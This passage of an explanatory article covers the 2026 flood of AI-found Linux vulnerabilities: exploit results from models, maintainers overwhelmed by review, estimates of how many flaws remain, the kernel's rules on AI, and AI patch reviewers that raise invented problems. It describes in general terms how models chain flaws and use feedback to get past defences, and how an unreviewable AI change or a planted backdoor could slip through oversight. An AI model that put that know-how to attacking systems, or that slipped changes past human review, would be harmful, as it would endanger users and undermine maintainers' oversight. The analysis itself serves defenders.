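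Linux resisted network attacks better. Mythos Preview found many remotely triggerable flaws, but after several thousand scans it hadn't managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence. That was in April 2026, and the models have since improved considerably.

An attacker also needs feedback. Carlini and colleagues expected FreeBSD's protections to block an attack on the 17-year-old flaw. They learned that those protections didn't cover the faulty code only when the model tried to build an exploit. A system's owner can make such experiments harder by keeping the source code secret, but this works less well now that Mythos Preview can reconstruct plausible source code from a compiled program. Anthropic has used this ability to find and exploit flaws in closed-source operating systems.

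Some flaws give much clearer feedback than others. Tools detect memory errors so reliably that all 112 that Anthropic sent to Firefox's developers were real. No such tool exists for logic errors, because a computer can't detect a broken rule that nobody has written down. An attacker also gets little feedback from a machine that can't be copied, such as a one-off industrial controller. Each failed attempt happens on the real target and may alert its owner.

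Isolation puts several barriers between an attacker and anything valuable. How much this helps depends on what feedback the attacker gets. Suppose there are three barriers, and a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past each. An attacker who can see which barriers have fallen can work on them one at a time and will need about 3,000 attempts on average, while one who learns only whether the whole attack worked will need about a billion. Rehearsing on a copy of the system lets the second attacker see which barriers have fallen and work on them one at a time too.

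Carlini and colleagues distinguish barriers that make an attack tedious from those that make it impossible. They expect the first kind to lose much of its value, because a model can work through many tedious steps quickly. Professional testers said that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

They count randomised memory addresses among the hard barriers, but their own results suggest that this overstates the protection. The model produced nearly a dozen Linux exploits that chained two to four flaws together, and in at least one it used the first flaw to discover the addresses. Randomisation is a hard barrier only while the addresses stay secret. An attacker would have to find a mistake in the proof's assumptions to get past a proven barrier like seL4's, and would have to get into the building to reach a machine with no network connection.

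## Can the people who maintain operating systems keep up?

Maintainers are only partly keeping up so far. Linux developers fixed about three times as many CVEs per release in mid-2026 as in earlier years, but the people who review kernel changes are overloaded, and some have cut back their duties. There are early signs that the load is easing in one part of the kernel.

### Three times as many fixes

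Linux developers release a new version every nine or ten weeks. They fixed about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026). The number rose to about 1,000 in version 7.0 and passed 1,500 in 7.2, which is more than 20 a day. Over two years, reports to the kernel's private security mailing list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. In May, Linus Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

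Microsoft, like Linux, is patching more flaws. It fixed 206 in June, 622 in July and a record 974 in September, according to a Register article quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). Those figures cover all of Microsoft's products, not only Windows.

Linux developers took a few months to be sure that AI was responsible for the increase in fixes. In March, *Networking for v7.0-rc3* (Kicinski, 2026) reported that a batch of networking fixes was almost twice the usual size. Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the kernel's networking code, suspected AI tools, but the data didn't clearly support him. In the spring, LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026) quoted Linus Torvalds as saying that the extra patches were "probably due to AI tooling". By August he was confident. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now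 the status quo* reports that he attributed the extra fixes to AI tools reviewing the code, while people still wrote and sent the patches.

Networking has the best figures on how this affected maintainers. Kicinski's *netdev development stats for 7.1* (2026) compares the spring release with a large one from late 2025. Messages on the networking mailing list rose by 21%, to 318 a day, but maintainers merged only 1.6% more changes. The number of contributors who had never had a change accepted rose from 76 to 107, and newcomers need more help. Only 42.9% of changes got a review from someone outside the author's company, the lowest share on record.

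People were sending the list about 150 patches every working day. At ten minutes each, a day's patches would take 25 hours to read, though many were new versions of earlier patches. Very few people share this work. Kicinski reviewed about one and a half times as many changes as the next most active reviewer and nearly four times as many as the third.

A few months later, Kicinski estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches handled for version 7.3, or 216 to 324, were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI. "We are completely overwhelmed," he wrote, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters*. The estimate is one maintainer's impression. Low-priority patches may well be correct, but reviewers have to read them before they can tell that they are low priority.

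In November, Lorenzo Stoakes, an engineer at Arm who reviews the kernel's memory-management code, announced that he would stop reviewing except in the areas he maintains himself. He told The Register that AI-generated work had gone from something he saw once a week to "half of what I see in review". The Register described him as another kernel developer stepping back because of overload. TechPowerUp's headline, *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*, goes too far, since Stoakes is keeping his own areas. But the general reviewing he gave up catches mistakes that an area's own maintainers miss. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that AI slop already wastes too much time and that "we're only at the start of this".

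### Why a CVE count is a poor measure of danger

Linux's CVE count goes up when developers fix a flaw, so a kernel full of flaws that nobody had noticed would have a count of zero. A rise from 500 CVEs to 1,500 therefore doesn't mean Linux became three times as dangerous.

The kernel's developers also have a policy of assigning a CVE number to nearly every fix that could matter for security, without first working out whether anyone could exploit the flaw. They do this because almost any mistake in a kernel might have some effect on security. TechSpot reports that most of the recent CVEs are low-priority or affect obsolete drivers and features.

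A flaw in a driver can't hurt a machine that doesn't include the driver. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Greg Kroah-Hartman (posting as Greg KH, 2026) recommends automatically comparing the files that each CVE affects with the files that a machine's kernel actually uses. On a normal system, he says, this leaves about 10% of the total. By that estimate, an administrator would need to look at about 150 of the 1,500 CVEs in a release, which is still a lot, and those 150 aren't necessarily the serious ones.

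Even the timing of CVE announcements can be misleading. His post was a reply to people alarmed by more than 400 kernel CVEs appearing on one Sunday in July. The CVEs had accumulated because he fell behind on reviewing them during six weeks of conferences and holidays.

The count also doesn't show when the mistakes were made. When Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh, shared his graph of CVEs per release, readers asked whether the newest versions were full of bugs. He joked that some tools seemed to have become better at finding bugs, and said that version 5.15, from 2021, had introduced the most CVEs. Another reader pointed out that the graph doesn't show how long attackers could have used each flaw.

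A better measure would count the flaws that attackers can use on real machines, weighted by how many machines haven't installed the fix. Publishing a fix makes a flaw more dangerous to anyone who hasn't installed it, because attackers can read the fix to learn where the flaw is. Kroah-Hartman expects at least 18 hard months and says people will have to keep updating throughout to be secure.

### One part of the kernel may be catching up

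On 8 November, Torvalds wrote that AI was behind much of the latest batch of fixes and that he would probably stop mentioning it, because people could now take it for granted. He also passed on news from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of Linux that runs small programs inside the kernel. Starovoitov said fixes for BPF were arriving faster than new reports, which Torvalds called "lovely if true". Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve but, Linuxiac reports, said most other areas hadn't reached that point.

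This is encouraging because BPF is an attractive target for attackers. A mistake in it can let a program supplied by an ordinary user interfere with the kernel. If maintainers can catch up there, they can keep up with at least some of the code where mistakes are dangerous.

The claim is about the queue, though, and the queue can shrink while many flaws remain. Suppose BPF's maintainers have 500 reports waiting, receive 100 a week and fix 110. They will clear the queue in 50 weeks, even if the code has 10,000 more flaws that nobody has reported. A stronger model could find many of those at once and fill the queue again.

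### Sparse or dense?

Security researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether vulnerabilities are sparse, so that fixing them uses up the supply, or dense, so that there are always plenty left. In 2004 Eric Rescorla, an internet security engineer, made the pessimistic case in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* He studied public records of flaws in several operating systems and other programs, and found little evidence that discoveries slowed as the software aged.

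Rescorla concluded that looking for flaws might not be worth the effort. Announcing a flaw helps attackers, because they learn about it and many users are slow to install the fix. The benefit of fixing it depends on whether attackers would otherwise have found it. If a program has thousands of flaws, attackers would probably have found different ones, so fixing this one hardly slows them down.

Andy Ozment replied in 2005 that independent researchers found the same flaws more often than this argument assumed. The next year, in *Milk or Wine*, he and Stuart Schechter examined seven and a half years of OpenBSD's history. They separated flaws already in the code when the study began from those developers added later, because the later flaws would have hidden any decline in reports of the original ones. Reports of the original flaws slowly became less frequent, and half of those reported were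 not found for at least 2.6 years.

Later estimates of how often people find the same flaw varied widely. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the figure at 15% to 20% for a set that included flaws in web browsers and Android. A low figure suggests that flaws are dense. Both estimates could be right, because the two groups studied different kinds of flaw.

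AI complicates the dispute because how many flaws can be found depends on who is looking. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found in 2026 was 27 years old, so it was in the code for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Reports of flaws fell during that period partly because searchers were running out of flaws they knew how to find.

AI also weakens Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws. If defenders and attackers use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, so each fix is more likely to remove one that an attacker would have used. A flaw that defenders know about but haven't fixed is also more dangerous than it used to be.

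### Estimating how many flaws remain

If two searches cover the same code, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of the total. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in the next catch have marks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Search A finds 900 flaws in a kernel. Search B, working independently, finds 600, and 60 of these are also on A's list. A therefore found 10% of B's flaws. If B's flaws are typical, A found about 10% of all the flaws, so there are about 9,000:

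total ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (900 × 600) ÷ 60 = 9,000

Together the searches found 900 + 600 − 60 = 1,440 different flaws, which leaves about 7,560 of the estimated 9,000 undiscovered. Chance variation in the overlap could move the estimated total by about 2,000 in either direction. If both searches had found the same 400 flaws, the estimated total would have been only 1,350, and the searches would already have found most of them.

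Luck is the smallest problem. The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is certainly false. Suppose the kernel really contains 150 conspicuous flaws and a huge number of obscure ones:

| Invented example | Really there | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous flaws | 150 | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Obscure flaws | 68,850 | 810 | 510 | 6 |
| All flaws | 69,000 | 900 | 600 | 60 |

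The bottom row has the same 900, 600 and 60 as before, but the true total is 69,000. Most of the overlap comes from flaws that any decent search would find, which makes both searches look more thorough than they are. Two AI models trained on much of the same text probably miss the same kinds of flaws, so this error is likely when both searches use AI.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If A mostly covers drivers and B mostly covers file systems, they will rarely find the same flaw, however few there are. False alarms also raise the estimate, because two searches seldom report the same one. In the first example, if half of the flaws found by only one search were false alarms, A would have found 480 real flaws and B 330, and the estimate would fall to 2,640. Failing to notice that two reports describe the same flaw also raises the estimate, because it makes the overlap too small.

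Finally, the method assumes that the set of flaws stays the same while people count them. Linux gains and loses flaws every day, and some fixes introduce new ones. If developers fixed 1,500 flaws per release and added 500, they would clear 9,000 flaws in nine releases, or a little over a year and a half. Clearing 69,000 at that rate would take more than a decade.

To try this on Linux, someone would need two complete lists of confirmed flaws from searches of the same version. OpenAI has one possible list, the 948 flaws from its October run, but nobody has published how many of them an independent search also found. The October run found far more flaws than OpenAI's July run, even after three months of fixes, which suggests that the supply of undiscovered flaws isn't close to running out.

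### What it takes to check one change

A kernel change starts as an email to a public mailing list. The author describes the problem, explains the solution and includes the altered lines. A reviewer then has to decide several things:

1. Is the problem real, and does the description match the code?
2. Does the change remove the cause, or only hide the symptom?
3. Does it follow the rules about locks and memory that the surrounding code relies on?
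4. Could it break programs or hardware that depend on the old behaviour?
5. Is it worth having at all, given that someone will have to look after it for years?

Reviewers reply with questions, and the author sends a new version. Once the reviewers are satisfied, the maintainer of that area accepts the change and passes it to Torvalds, usually with many other changes. Developers then test the combined kernel in weekly trial versions for about two months before its release.

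The number of lines a patch changes is a bad guide to how much work it takes to review. A patch that adds 1 to a count of the programs using a piece of memory takes seconds to read, but to check it, a reviewer has to find every place where the kernel raises or lowers that count, including error paths that rarely run.

This process has always depended on the author having done some of the thinking. Jonathan Corbet, who edits the news site LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation, describes a newcomer who sent many pages of machine-generated text to fill in the memory-management manual. Reviewers asked pointed questions and got no answer. Corbet notes that in the past, someone who had written that many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them. Writing a patch used to take effort, which discouraged people from sending work they didn't care about. AI has removed that barrier,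 but reviewing a patch still takes as long as it did before.

### The kernel's rules on AI

The Linux kernel project allows AI-assisted code but holds a person responsible for it. Maintainers agreed on this at a summit in late 2025, and the written rules came with version 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

Every change to the Linux kernel needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the sender certifies that they have the right to contribute the code. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents from adding this line. The person who adds it must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

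The rules for finding bugs are stricter. For any nontrivial bug, the AI should try to build a test that demonstrates it, and stop if the bug isn't real. It must then write a fix, check that it works, and state plainly what it couldn't build or test. It must never send anything itself. According to the document, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

It also claims that, with very few exceptions, an AI that can find a bug can fix it. That seems optimistic, because many AI patches stop a crash without removing the cause. The requirement is still sensible, since an attempted fix at least gives the reviewer something to test.

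The Linux kernel's rules originally asked people to add an "Assisted-by" line when they had used AI. In October 2026, maintainers moved to drop it. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that the main maintainers had already decided, while Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) described the change the next day as a proposal. According to LWN's account of the discussion, quoted in LPAR's critical blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers would still want to know how a patch was made, but its author would say so in the covering email instead of the permanent record.

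In *Documentation*, the mailing-list thread on removing the rule, Kroah-Hartman asked to keep the line so that he would know when someone was using a language model and could review the patch accordingly. Another contributor pointed out that a second kernel document still included a request to disclose such tools.

Torvalds has long opposed special rules for AI. Brown (2027), in *Zack's Kernel News*, quotes him calling AI "just another tool" in November 2025, although he conceded that it could make the results "potentially much more subtle". LPAR objects that without the line disclosing AI use, it will be hard to tell whether AI wrote the code behind a serious defect. The objection has some force because, although the line was never reliable since people could leave it out, removing it will leave even less data for comparing AI's mistakes with people's.

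### Using AI to review AI

If AI has made changes easier to write, it might also make them easier to check. In 2026 kernel developers began using Sashiko, an AI system that reads patches on the mailing lists and comments on them. Kicinski reported in April that it seemed much better at spotting bugs than the networking team's earlier tool, but that most of the bugs it found had nothing to do with the patch under review. It also raised possible problems that it hadn't confirmed. As a result, Kicinski said, maintainers were spending about half of their time trying to disprove AI reviews.

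Things got worse when the comments were published immediately, because authors sometimes rewrote their patches to satisfy incorrect feedback. Others struggled to get new drivers accepted because the AI reviews were so thorough. Kicinski said he wasn't criticising the tools and thanked the people who built them.

Some of these problems have straightforward fixes. In *Networking deletions for 7.1*, Roman Gushchin (2026), who works on Sashiko, planned to move old bugs from reviews of new patches into a database, sorted by file and without duplicates. Maintainers could then look at old bugs when they had time, and the author of a small patch wouldn't be held responsible for bugs in twenty-year-old code.

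The argument over Sashiko peaked in July. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Torvalds told critics that Linux wasn't an anti-AI project and that AI was clearly useful. Posch reports that in August Kicinski announced funding to use Meta's language models on patches, with several leading models checking each patch to filter out invented problems.

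Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models flags 60% of bad patches and 20% of good ones (these numbers are invented). If their errors were independent, rejecting only the patches that all three flagged would reject just 0.8% of good patches, saving reviewers a great deal of time, but it would catch only about 22% of bad ones. Rejecting any patch that at least one model flagged would catch 94% of bad patches but also reject 49% of good ones. If the models tended to miss the same bad patches, they would catch fewer than 94%.

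So AI reviewers can help people decide what to read first, but they can't yet read it for them. Cost is also a constraint. Kicinski said in April that the existing reviews already used the whole budget, and that the maintainers had no time for the engineering work the tools needed.

### If people could no longer check the changes

Suppose AI got good enough that nearly all its changes were correct, and produced ten times as many. Maintainers would have to either leave known flaws unfixed while the changes waited for review or merge code that nobody had read carefully.

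Maintainers could check a random sample. If they examined 300 changes out of 3,000 and found nothing wrong, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% were bad. That might be better than the current process, since human reviewers also miss things. But nearly 30 bad changes could still get through, and sampling is a poor defence against sabotage, where one bad change is enough. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logging in took half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The contributor who inserted it had spent about two years earning the trust needed to do so.

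Maintainers could also reduce the amount of code that needs checking. TechSpot reports that earlier in 2026 they deleted a batch of old drivers and all of the kernel's support for ISDN, an outdated kind of digital telephone line. The deleted code had contained dozens of CVEs. Deletion works well for code that nobody uses, but it won't help with the scheduler or the file systems. For those, people might review only a specification and use formal verification to check the code against it, as researchers have done for small kernels.

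Changes that were too strange to understand would be harder to deal with than a flood of ordinary ones, because hiring more reviewers wouldn't help. This problem is mostly hypothetical so far, since the AI patches that overwhelmed Linux's maintainers in 2026 were largely small fixes and clean-ups. Maintainers can also reject a change when its author can't explain it. But if the change fixed a serious flaw, rejecting it would leave users exposed until someone found a fix that people could understand.

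Accepting code that nobody understands would make the kernel harder to change later. Developers constantly alter old code, and to do that safely they need to know which of its details matter. If nobody knew why a piece of the kernel worked, people would have to leave it alone or ask an AI to change it, and each AI-made change could make the next one harder for people to follow. Under the current rules, a person would still sign for every patch, but there might be nobody who could answer a reviewer's questions about it.
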